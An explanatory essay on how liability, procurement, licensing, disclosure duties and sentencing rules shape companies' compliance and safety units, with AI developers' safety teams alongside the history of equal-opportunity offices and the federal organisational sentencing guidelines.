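# How law shapes companies' internal compliance and safety units, including those of AI developers

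## How law shapes a company's internal organisation

An internal safety unit is a team, officer or committee inside a company whose job is to find and reduce the harm the company's activities may cause. The related compliance function is the staff and procedures a company uses to try to make its own people follow the law. Banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have had such bodies for decades, and the companies that train the most capable AI models now have them too. Managers sometimes set one up by choice, but often they do so because a statute, a contract or a court has made it expensive not to. Scholars have long argued about whether units created under this pressure do much good.

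In 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) should benefit all of humanity. In early 2026 it disbanded the team and moved the seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. No law required OpenAI to have the team, so it needed no outside approval to disband it. OpenAI had also dissolved an earlier group, Superalignment, despite publicly promising it 20 percent of the company's computing resources. According to an opinion piece in Lawfare, this happened almost as soon as the group's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and Leike complained that his team had been "struggling for compute".

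Federal regulations require a company that makes medicines for the American market to have a quality control unit. *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in the online edition of those regulations (eCFR), gives the unit the power to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs, and to review production records for errors. If the company breaks these manufacturing rules, federal drug law treats the medicine as adulterated and bars the company from selling it, even if nothing is wrong with the pills. A manager who closed the unit to save money would therefore put the whole product line at risk.

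The law clearly makes the drug maker's unit harder for the company to close, but that doesn't mean the unit does better work. Managers may listen to a team they asked for and merely tolerate one they are required to have.

### Liability, purchasing and licences

Legal pressure reaches a company's organisation mainly through liability, government purchasing and licensing.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. The injured person sues and must show that the company's conduct caused the injury. Under negligence, the ordinary standard, the court also asks whether the company took reasonable care. If it did, it pays nothing. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), American courts consider whether the company broke a safety statute, whether it fell short of its industry's standards and customs, and what experts think. Under strict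 liability, a company pays however careful it was, but courts reserve that rule for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, and for parts of the law on defective products.

Neither strict liability nor negligence explicitly requires a company to have a safety team, but both can give it a financial reason to. Suppose, hypothetically, that a team costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 5 percent to 2 percent. Under strict liability, the company's expected damages fall from $5 million to $2 million, a saving of $3 million, which is more than the team costs. Under negligence, the team could save the full $5 million if courts would find the company careless without it but accept it as reasonable care. If the company has only $50 million to lose, the savings halve to $1.5 million under strict liability and $2.5 million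 under negligence, so under strict liability the team costs more than it saves. The savings would halve in the same way if, instead, only half the victims could prove who had caused the accident.

Both problems arise with AI. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and the threat of damages can't make a company guard against a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. They add that most cases settle and the rest can take years. For the most capable AI, they would probably choose regulation over tort law (the law of suits over injury) if they had to pick one, but they want both, partly because courts can judge each new case on its facts while a regulator's rules go out of date.

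Under negligence law, how much a safety team reduces a company's liability also depends on what a judge or jury can see. A team with a charter and signed reports looks like evidence of care, and it may earn the company much the same credit whether or not anyone acted on the reports. A company may therefore benefit from a symbolic structure, meaning an office, policy or procedure that signals attention to law, whether or not it changes conduct. But written records can also weaken a company's defence. A company is normally liable only for harm it could have foreseen, and a developer that has acknowledged a danger in writing will find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

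Government purchasing shapes a company's internal organisation through contract terms, which apply before anyone has been harmed. An agency requires a supplier to have, for example, a code of conduct, a trained compliance officer and a way for staff to report fraud. The bidder certifies that it has them. If the certification proves false, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or exclude the company from later bids. The effect depends on how much of the company's business comes from government. A shipyard that depends on naval orders will set up whatever office the navy requires, while a software company with a few public clients can decline the work and change nothing.

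Licensing requires a company to get permission before it starts operating. The applicant tells the regulator who will be responsible for safety, what training those people have and whom they can overrule. The regulator examines the plan, attaches conditions, sends inspectors and can suspend the licence if the company's actual organisation no longer matches the plan. No other legal tool threatens a company's whole income in this way. Licensing is also the hardest for the regulator to run, because the regulator has to know in advance what a sound organisation looks like. It may also hesitate to close a plant that a region depends on, and companies know this.

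Disclosure duties and negotiated settlements can also shape a company's internal organisation. A disclosure law makes a company publish how it manages a risk, and leaves investors, journalists and officials to react. In a settlement, a prosecutor or attorney general agrees to end a case or withhold an objection, and the company promises changes in return, which may include a new committee or an outside monitor. The company agrees to these changes under pressure from a current or possible lawsuit.

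### Requiring, rewarding, protecting, describing

Law can affect a company's internal structure in four ways: it can require the structure, reward it, protect the people who work in it, or require only that the company describe it.

The drug rule is a plain requirement, though it leaves the company a good deal of freedom. The company decides what the unit's procedures are, but it must put them in writing and staff must follow them. Rules that require a company to plan and run its own system for controlling a risk, without specifying the technical measures, are called management-based regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers choose to sign, is looser still. A signatory must assign responsibility for checking that its risk management is adequate and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain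 in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the signatory can decide who does the checking.

When the law rewards a company for having an internal structure, the company can still go without one and accept the legal risk. The negligence standard works this way, as does duty-based liability, under which a company's penalty falls if it monitored, reported or cooperated as the law requires. Rewards create a problem of proof, because someone has to decide after the event whether the structure deserved credit.

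Protecting staff means forbidding the company to dismiss or punish people for doing safety work or for reporting what they found. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue for this from their own experience in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI had fired all three from safety and alignment jobs the week before they wrote, in the autumn of 2026. They say that people doing this work see risks before anyone else does, and that abrupt dismissals leave colleagues guessing "where the line is". Their account is contested, and they were writing to the company's oversight bodies rather than to a court. But whoever was right about the dismissals, requiring a company to have a safety unit achieves little if the unit's members can be fired or punished for reporting bad news.

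The duty to describe is the lightest of the four, and AI developers, who used to publish descriptions voluntarily, have recently become legally obliged to do so. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published document on how it assesses and controls severe risks from its models. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, welcomed the effort and noted that it "wasn't strictly required" (Fortune, 2025). On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same models as those laws and counts a risk as systemic if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.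 The *Preparedness Framework* remains in use alongside it, with OpenAI's own definitions. OpenAI still chooses the tests and the people who run them. California's law also requires developers to follow what they have published, so a description the company wrote itself can become closer to a requirement.

### The usual parts of a control system

The law shapes a fairly standard set of roles and structures within companies. The board of directors is responsible for the whole company and often delegates particular subjects to committees, such as an audit or risk committee. Managers may include a chief risk officer, who tracks what could go wrong, and a chief compliance officer, who oversees compliance with the law. Internal audit checks whether the rest of the company's controls work. A whistleblowing channel, usually a hotline or a named official, lets employees report a problem without going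 through the boss who may have caused it.

Companies commonly fit these parts together using the three lines model. Operating staff manage risk in their daily work, a separate risk function advises and challenges them, and internal audit checks both. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, publishes the standard account. Under its 2020 text, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and meets that person without managers present. Chief risk and compliance officers may also have a direct line to the board, and some regulators require one, but these officers belong to management. The IIA states that their function is "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. The IIA's *Statements of Position* replaced the 2020 text on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines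 Model* (Mims, 2026) finds the core structure unchanged.

According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a short history by a seller of risk software, Britain's financial regulator noticed in 2003 that many firms had already adopted the "three lines of defence" model. European associations of risk managers and auditors put the model into guidance in 2010, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) issued its own version in 2013, and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, referred to it in 2015. The sociologist Lauren Edelman coined the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which companies' habits become something that supervisors cite.

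### What an AI developer's safety unit does

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their safety staff test models, advise on release and watch what happens afterwards. OpenAI's published documents give the company's own, fairly full account of this work.

Testing starts with a list of feared abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI divides each ability into tiers. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Staff run standard evaluations first. Weak results can help rule out an ability, but strong results don't prove that the model has it, so staff also bring in experts to try to misuse the model, as well as outside testers. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the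 first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments, advises on releases and recommends which safeguards a model needs. Management makes the final decision, as The Decoder reported when the framework changed in 2025. On this account, management can overrule the group if it recommends against a release, whereas a drug maker's quality unit can itself reject a batch.

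After release, automated filters and human reviewers look for misuse, and response teams investigate incidents and decide whether the law requires the company to report them. The work now also starts well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) begins with sealed test environments during research and close monitoring of models that its own staff use.

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) maps the three lines onto an AI company as developers, a risk department and internal audit. Real safety teams fit this model less neatly, because the same people may build a safeguard and judge whether it is sufficient. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the leaders for each subject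 all reported to its head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both accounts and describes the trade-off between the two designs. A central team can assess the risks as a whole and be held responsible for a decision, but its warnings can also be filed without being acted on. Specialists who work beside the engineers know the models better but are less independent of the people who want to release them.

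Internal audit seems to be the function that AI developers have developed least. At the end of 2025 Gomez and colleagues found plenty of outside testing of particular models but little evidence that anyone was checking governance across a whole company. They estimate that audits of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest and cost most, while audits of committees and decision rights are cheap and stay useful longer. That may be one reason why lawmakers regulate companies' internal structure. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has since brought in assessors from four outside organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, to examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. These assessors add outside assurance, but they are not an audit department that answers to the board.

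### Conduct and neutrality

A structure that law has helped to create may not change what the company does. Researchers use the word "decoupling" for a gap between a company's formal structure and what its staff do, and the gap is hard to measure from outside. Comparing companies that have a safety unit with companies that don't is unreliable, because careful companies may be more likely to set one up, and so may companies that have just had a disaster. The order of events can also mislead. TNW points out that OpenAI slowed the release of a model on safety grounds in early August 2026, just after the reported end of the team whose job was to prompt such decisions, so somebody at the company was still making them. Good evidence would have to come from conduct, such as a release that the unit delayed, an accident rate that fell after the rule took effect, or a warning that managers overrode.

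It is also unclear whether a regulator can be neutral about company structure in what it requires, what it credits or whom it burdens. An agency that orders every company to appoint a risk officer has taken a view about how to run a company. One that only offers credit for good compliance still has to decide what good compliance looks like, and companies will organise themselves to match. The same requirement also burdens small companies more. A bank with 50,000 employees can easily afford another officer's salary, while a company of twenty may have to employ one fewer engineer.

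## Discrimination law and the American personnel office

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress did not define "discrimination" or require employers to open an office, train their managers or write a complaint procedure. Over the next few decades, American employers nevertheless created many equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and diversity programmes.

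Lauren Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016) explains how this happened, setting out her theory of legal endogeneity in full. In this theory, Congress passes an ambiguous law, personnel managers and lawyers tell employers what it probably means, and employers adopt the structures these advisers recommend. As the structures spread, managers reinterpret the law's aims as part of running a business well. When an employee sues, the company's lawyers point to the structures, and judges gradually come to treat them as evidence that the company obeyed the law. Employers thus help to write the standard that courts apply to them. Dobbin's admiring 2018 review of the book, *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, compares this to letting the foxes rather than the hens decide what counts as compliance.

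### A ban without instructions

In the 1960s the vagueness of the Act caused employers little trouble, because sanctions were rare. Then in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court held that a job test that screened out one group more than another could be illegal even if the employer had not meant to discriminate. In 1972 Congress allowed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, to sue employers. According to *The Strength of a Weak State* (Dobbin and Sutton, 1998), Title VII suits rose from several hundred a year in the early 1970s to more than 5,000 in the late 1970s.

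Employers therefore faced a growing risk and had no reliable way to reduce it. Courts kept changing their minds about whether hiring quotas and written tests were legal. Employers tried many approaches, and by the end of the 1970s the researcher Kenneth Marino counted 33 new antidiscrimination practices in wide use.

Dobbin and Sutton contrast American law, which vaguely outlawed discrimination against disabled people, with French law, which required employers to set aside 3 percent of jobs for them. An employer can meet a quota by counting, but needs someone to interpret a vague ban. Dobbin and Sutton think this difference is one reason French companies were slow to develop the internal legal codes that American companies had, although they did not test the comparison.

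### Personnel managers as interpreters

The people who offered to interpret the Act were mostly personnel managers, along with lawyers and consultants. Their journals and the *Harvard Business Review* ran articles such as "Make Your EEO [equal employment opportunity] Program Court-Proof". A 1973 article recommended setting up an antidiscrimination office outside the personnel department and as high in the company as practical. Marino advised a "good-faith-effort strategy" built around a special office, whose existence would show that the employer was trying to work out how to comply.

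Measures against sexual harassment developed in the same way. In 1980 the EEOC issued guidelines that treated harassment as a violation of Title VII but contained no guidance on how to prevent it. Management journals recommended supervisor training, ombudspersons, grievance procedures and published rules.

Dobbin and Sutton say that these advisers exaggerated the risk of lawsuits to win staff and budgets from senior managers, who were in no position to check. In *How HR Created Affirmative Action*, Glass (2011) describes the thesis of Dobbin's history of the period as being that activists fought in the streets and politicians passed laws, but personnel managers inside companies produced the equal-opportunity policies.

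The advice also affected how companies treated employees in general. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, studied personnel practices in 52 organisations and concluded that the civil rights laws had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, which encouraged employers to give all staff some form of due process. Meyer and Scott and their co-authors tracked disciplinary hearings and grievance procedures for non-union staff at nearly 300 employers from 1955 to 1985. They found that the influence of the personnel profession and uncertainty about government mandates explained the spread of these procedures better than the employers' internal structure or position in the labour market. Dobbin, Sutton and colleagues (1993), in *Equal Opportunity Law and the Construction of Internal Labor Markets*, reached a similar conclusion about formal internal promotion systems.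 Some of this work comes from the same group of researchers and seems to use the same survey, so the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it appears.

### How the offices spread

Edelman's best-known early paper, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), examined the spread of equal-opportunity offices and rules. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, Edelman argued that the Civil Rights Act had left organisations to work out for themselves what discrimination meant and how to measure compliance. Edelman collected the data by telephone, and 54 percent of the organisations in the sample took part. Dobbin and Sutton cite Edelman's figures showing that the average company's affirmative action office had fewer than two employees, while the average public agency's had more than seven. An office of one or two people can achieve a good deal if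 it has access to the chief executive, but it can't review every hiring decision in a large company.

Dobbin and Sutton's study covered 279 public, private and non-profit organisations with at least 50 employees in California, New Jersey and Virginia. In the mid-1980s they asked each one whether and when it had created various offices since 1955. They then estimated how the chance of creating an office in a given year changed after each new law, allowing for size, unions, sector and other factors.

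Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, the share of these employers with a personnel office doubled to 70 percent. The share with a benefits office also doubled, to 35 percent, as did the share with a health and safety office, to just over 30 percent. Equal-opportunity offices or officers first appeared in 1968, and by 1985 about 40 percent of the employers had one.

All this might have happened anyway, since large organisations tend to add departments as they age. Dobbin and Sutton therefore also looked at labour relations offices, which deal with unions. Congress passed no major law in these years that would have encouraged employers to create these offices, and they did not generally become more common. This comparison is probably the study's best evidence that law mattered.

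From 1981, the Reagan administration told the EEOC to bring fewer cases and halved the staff of the agency that policed federal contractors, who had extra duties under a presidential order. Employers still added personnel, benefits and equal-opportunity offices at about the same rate as before, which suggests that companies did not create these offices only because they feared enforcement.

It is harder to credit the law with the spread of health and safety offices. Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, but the rate at which employers created these offices rose clearly only ten years later, after 1980, just as enforcement weakened. Dobbin and Sutton attribute the rise to a new belief that such offices were good for business. Their survey also asked people about the past, and it left out employers that had closed before 1985. Fewer than half of those contacted returned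 a questionnaire, and Dobbin and Sutton suspect that organisations with personnel offices were more likely to reply.

### From legal duty to good management

Companies kept creating compliance offices even though the government had largely stopped checking. Edelman attributes this to "managerialization", in which managers fit legal ideas into their own ways of thinking about a business. Dobbin and Sutton found that in 1975 journal writers advised executives to set up these offices to comply with the law. By 1985, writers in the same journals were arguing that the offices helped executives manage staff efficiently. The specialists had good reason to change the argument, since their jobs depended on it.

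Kelly and Dobbin, in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, trace how equal-opportunity work changed. Employers hired antidiscrimination specialists in the 1970s, when enforcement was active and the rules were unclear. After the Reagan administration cut enforcement, equal-opportunity programmes survived under a new name, and consultants now justified them by arguing that a varied workforce brought a wider range of skills and ideas. By 1986 the National Association of Manufacturers was describing affirmative action as a business policy that had benefited industry.

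Dobbin and Sutton have some statistical support for this account. Of the relationships they tested between an employer's characteristics and its creation of an office, 15 were statistically significant before the new laws, six after them, and only one after 1980. This suggests that employers of every kind had begun to create the offices routinely. But the last period lasted only five years, so part of the fall may reflect having less data.

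The new rationale changed what the programmes were for. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) cites earlier research in which managers widened "diversity" to include differences such as style of dress, and treated racism and sexism as personality clashes or poor communication. A company could do well by that standard without promoting any Black employees. But companies might have closed many of these offices in the 1980s if the specialists had kept defending them purely as legal protection.

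### How judges treated the structures

The last stage of Edelman's theory takes place in court. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested it in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion. For each of 45 kinds of structure, such as grievance procedures, antidiscrimination policies and formal evaluations, they recorded whether the judge mentioned it, considered it relevant to the question of discrimination, and deferred to it.

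Judicial deference, in this research, means that a judge infers from a structure that the employer did not discriminate, without seriously asking whether the structure worked. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), for example, an appeal court counted a dismissed employee's failure to use the hospital's grievance procedure against him, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". The court did not defer in *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), where the employer said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. The court examined the rule, noticed that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman.

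Deference grew over the period. In the federal district courts, which hear cases first, judges deferred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, the rate rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Edelman and colleagues found that deference was most common when the employee had little power and when the judge had to decide something that nobody could observe directly, such as a manager's motive.

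Using the same opinions, Krieger and colleagues tested whether employers won more often when judges deferred to the employers' structures. Employees won at least something in 43 percent of cases. In their statistical model, each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it reduced the odds of this by about two-thirds, nearly as much as a structure that the judge had examined and found adequate (about 70 percent). Deference made a bigger difference in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

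This doesn't clearly show whether deference causes employers to win. A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention the grievance procedure only to fill out the opinion. Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions can't settle the matter, but they offer some evidence against this explanation. The link between deference and employer wins held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and when employers asked for judgment without a trial in intentional discrimination cases, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. These checks account for the judge's politics better than they account for the strength of the case. If an employee has little evidence, the judge has less reason to look closely at the company's procedures, and the employee will probably lose anyway.

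Employers also influence which cases produce a written opinion. Dobbin's review describes how companies, expecting to be in court again, quickly settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one. An employee who sues once has no such long-term strategy. Edelman also found that some employees' lawyers advised their clients to drop a case when the employer produced a diversity programme, and those disputes never appear in a sample of judicial opinions.

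### The complaint procedure as a defence

In 1998, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Supreme Court made internal complaint procedures part of the test for when an employer is liable for a supervisor's sexual harassment of an employee. If the harassment leads to a tangible job action, such as dismissal or demotion, the employer is liable and has no defence. Otherwise, the employer can avoid liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure or other protection it provided.

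Suppose a supervisor makes sexual remarks to an employee for a year but never threatens her job or pay. If the company has a sound complaint procedure and she never uses it, she may lose her case even if the judge believes everything she says. If she complains at once and the company does nothing, the defence should fail. The Court wanted to encourage employers to stop harassment early and employees to report it. The decisions did not require employers to have a procedure, but an employer without one would now find it much harder to defend itself.

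The Court did not intend just any procedure to be enough. Beth Ann Faragher, a lifeguard, won her case partly because the city had never given its beach staff its harassment policy. But Dobbin argues that judges may now ignore evidence of widespread harassment, look for a grievance procedure and "check the box".

*Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case from 2000, shows how this can happen. The company's policy told employees to report harassment first to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser. The policy also did not promise to protect people who complained. The employee testified that she and several colleagues had been too frightened to use it, and pointed out that it fell short of the EEOC's guidance. The court replied that the guidance was not binding and that "any reasonable policy will do", and ruled for the employer.

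Whether an employee was unreasonable not to complain depends on what usually happens to people who do. Dobbin reports that the EEOC was receiving about 80,000 discrimination complaints a year, that only a small fraction of those who complained gained anything, and that nearly half alleged retaliation at work. Allegations aren't proof, but these figures make staying silent look fairly sensible. This is also a problem for the company, because managers won't learn where the harassment is from a procedure that people are afraid to use.

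The opinions that Edelman and colleagues studied end in 1999, so they contain little evidence of how the 1998 decisions affected later cases or how often courts have ruled as the *Leopold* court did. Before those decisions, judges had deferred less often in harassment cases than in cases about intentional discrimination, where no Supreme Court ruling had given complaint procedures the same role.

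### Which programmes changed who became a manager

Edelman's work explains why employers adopt these structures and how judges treat them. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, tried to measure directly whether the structures reduce inequality. They studied 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002, using the reports on race and sex that larger employers must file with the EEOC every year and interviews about when each workplace had started and stopped seven kinds of programme. This let them compare the same workplace before and after it adopted a programme, while allowing for national trends and for changes in its size, local labour market and legal troubles.

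Three of the programmes made somebody responsible for results. An affirmative action plan sets yearly goals for hiring and promotion and usually puts an officer in charge of them. Some employers appointed full-time diversity staff, and others set up a committee from different departments to find problems and monitor progress. The other four aimed at individuals. Training and performance evaluations were supposed to reduce bias among managers, and networking and mentoring to help women and minority employees make useful contacts.

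The table shows Kalev and colleagues' estimates of the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. A dash means they found no statistically clear change.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
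| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |

Committees and full-time staff were the only programmes followed by gains for white women, Black women and Black men. Training had no measurable effect for white women or Black men and was followed by a decline for Black women. Yet by 2002 about 39 percent of the workplaces offered training, while 19 percent had a committee and 11 percent had full-time staff. Training was more common than committees even though it can be expensive and committees need no extra staff or consultants.

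The percentages make the changes look larger than they were, because so few managers were Black to begin with. In the average workplace that set up a committee, Black women went from 1.4 to 1.8 percent of managers and white women from 23 to about 26 percent. The federal reports put nearly all managers into a single category, so Kalev and colleagues could not tell whether any of the gains were in senior jobs.

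Kalev and colleagues begin their explanation of why a committee would do better than a training course with decoupling, the gap between a company's formal goals and its daily practice. Managers have production quotas and budgets to meet, and they can easily neglect a goal that belongs to everyone in general. Someone whose job is to check the figures every year can notice that a department never promotes women and ask its head to explain. A committee may also work because its members return to their different departments with some responsibility for the result. After a training course, nobody has to report on what happened next. Some laboratory studies and surveys also suggest that training can provoke resentment or make people more aware of stereotypes.

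The data offer some support for this explanation. In workplaces that had also made someone responsible, training and evaluations were followed by gains for white women, and mentoring did more for Black women. Training also had better results among federal contractors, whom the government expected to put someone in charge of compliance. Among other employers, training was followed by declines for both white and Black women.

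An employer that sets up a committee may be more serious about change than one that arranges training. Kalev and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between workplaces by comparing each one with its own past, but an employer can also become more serious over time. They also checked whether diversity had already begun to rise two or three years before a programme started, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted the programme at some point. The results were much the same. A randomised trial would be more convincing, but nobody ran one on this scale.

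Lawsuits also had an effect. After a workplace's first discrimination suit, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 15 percent, and the odds for Black women and Black men rose by 3 to 5 percent. None of these groups made gains after an employer merely held a federal contract, but white women and Black men did after a government compliance review. Employers seem to have responded more to being reviewed than to holding a contract.

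### When structures work, and whether courts can tell

An equal-opportunity office that exists mainly to impress judges may still change who gets promoted. *Working Law* leaves open when this happens. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) lists that question for later research, along with how power affects which symbols become established and whether legal reform can limit endogeneity.

Kalev and colleagues partly answer the first question with their finding that a structure is more likely to work if a particular person or group has to check results and has enough authority to act on them. They also cite earlier work by Edelman and Stephen Petterson, who found that equal-opportunity departments increased diversity only indirectly, by expanding recruitment programmes. A study that looked only for a direct effect would have concluded that those departments were ineffective. All this evidence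 concerns hiring and promotion, however, and doesn't show that a harassment procedure works under the same conditions.

Krieger and colleagues want judges to stop treating the existence of a structure as evidence and to ask whether it is adequate, fairly applied and effective. Some of this would be easy. A judge can read a harassment policy to see whether it lets an employee complain to someone other than the harasser, and can ask what happened to the last few people who complained.

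Judging a diversity programme is harder, because the effects are too small to see in one company. In a workplace with 90 managers, a rise in the share of Black women from 1.4 to 1.8 percent amounts to less than half a person. Kalev and colleagues could detect such a change only by combining data from hundreds of workplaces over three decades. A court would have to rely on such research to learn which structures tend to work, then check whether the employer's version had the features that mattered. Employers' lawyers would read the same research, so if judges began to give credit for committees, many companies would presumably set up committees, some of which would rarely meet.

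Alternatively, the government could decide more of the content itself. Dobbin mentions sociologist Anthony Chen's view that civil rights activists might have done better to wait for a stronger law, with an agency that could set standards for employers. That would leave personnel managers less to interpret, but Congress would have to agree on the standards, and in 1964 it could not even agree on a definition of discrimination.

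Numerical goals fall somewhere between the two. Kalev and colleagues cite research by the economist Jonathan Leonard on 3,091 federal contractors that had written affirmative action plans. The goals were far too optimistic, and almost no employer met them, but the goals for white women, Black women and Black men had positive effects on hiring.

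## Corporate crime, directors' duties and the compliance department

Title VII left employers to guess which internal structures would satisfy a judge. Federal criminal law has been more specific since 1991. That year the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing rules for federal judges, listed what an effective compliance programme contains and provided for a lower fine if a convicted company had one. Prosecutors now also ask about the programme before deciding whether to charge a company. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who never tried to oversee compliance.

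### Guilty because an employee was

A company can be guilty of a federal crime because a single employee committed it. The Supreme Court accepted this in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after a railway's assistant traffic manager gave a sugar company illegal rebates on freight. The employee doesn't have to be senior, but must have acted within the scope of the job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company.

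A company can be convicted of a crime committed by an employee even if it told employees not to commit it. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, had threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it paid into a fund to attract conventions to the city. An appeal court upheld Hilton's conviction even though the agent's superiors had told him to keep out of it.

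A careful company can therefore be as guilty as a careless one. This is a kind of strict liability, and it seems to give a company a strong reason to keep its employees honest.

### How strict liability can discourage monitoring

The law professors Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman argued in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that strict liability can discourage companies from monitoring their employees. Monitoring prevents some offences, because employees expect to be caught. But it also uncovers offences that the government would otherwise have missed, and the company pays for each of those. If these extra penalties exceed what the company saves through prevention, it saves money by not monitoring.

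The numbers in this example are invented. The fine is 50 for each offence the government detects.

| | Offences | Share detected | Fine for each detected offence | Cost of monitoring | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | 10% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Monitoring, full fine | 6 | 30% | 50 | 5 | 95 |
| Monitoring, fine cut by 75% | 6 | 30% | 12.5 | 5 | 27.5 |

Monitoring prevents four offences out of ten, which is what the public wants. But the expected number of detected offences rises from 1 to 1.8, so under strict liability the company's costs nearly double. A bigger fine makes this worse. At 100 per offence, the company would expect to pay 100 without monitoring and 185 with it. The cut in the fine changes the company's choice only if it is large enough, which in this example means more than 50 percent. A cut of exactly 50 percent leaves the company no better off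 for monitoring, and a smaller cut leaves it worse off.

Strict liability doesn't always have this effect. If monitoring raised the detection rate only to 12 percent, the company would expect to pay 41 and would monitor even without a discount. The argument therefore matters most for offences that outsiders rarely discover by themselves, such as bribery, and less for events such as explosions, which are hard to hide whether or not the company has a compliance department.

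Arlen and Kraakman propose a form of duty-based liability, under which a company that does its duty pays a smaller fine but still pays one. In the example, a company that paid no fines after monitoring would bear a cost of only 5 while its employees committed six offences, so it would have little reason to give up a line of business that leads to crime. A remaining fine gives it some incentive to do so.

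### The sentencing guidelines

The organisational guidelines took effect on 1 November 1991. Jackson and Grilli count only two comprehensive amendments in the next 26 years in *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) describes the approach as "carrot and stick" and its purpose as getting organisations to police themselves. Since 2005, federal judges have been required to consider the guidelines but not to follow them.

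The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) sets out what a compliance programme needs to earn credit. The company must have standards and procedures for preventing crime, and its board must know how the programme works and oversee it. A named senior manager must take overall responsibility. Whoever runs the programme day to day needs adequate resources, enough authority and direct access to the board. The company must also train its staff, audit for crimes, offer a way to report them without fear of retaliation, discipline offenders, and fix whatever went wrong. It must keep reassessing which crimes its business makes likely. For instance, a company whose sales staff can set their own prices needs controls against price-fixing.

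Small companies can do this informally, with staff meetings and an owner who walks around and watches. If a company of any size ignores "applicable industry practice", that counts against its programme. The rules therefore involve some legal endogeneity, because what other companies already do helps to define what a judge should expect.

The fine starts from a base amount, usually the highest of three figures: the company's gain from the crime, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a sum from a table of offence levels. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5. The score rises if, for example, senior managers took part or the company obstructed the investigation, and falls by 3 if the company had an effective compliance programme. Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier, and the judge multiplies the base fine by each to get the fine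 range. The accompanying table assumes a base fine of $10 million.

| Score without credit | Fine range | Score with credit | Fine range | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10m–$20m | 2 | $4m–$8m | 60% |
| 8 | $16m–$32m | 5 | $10m–$20m | 37.5% |
| 10 | $20m–$40m | 7 | $14m–$28m | 30% |

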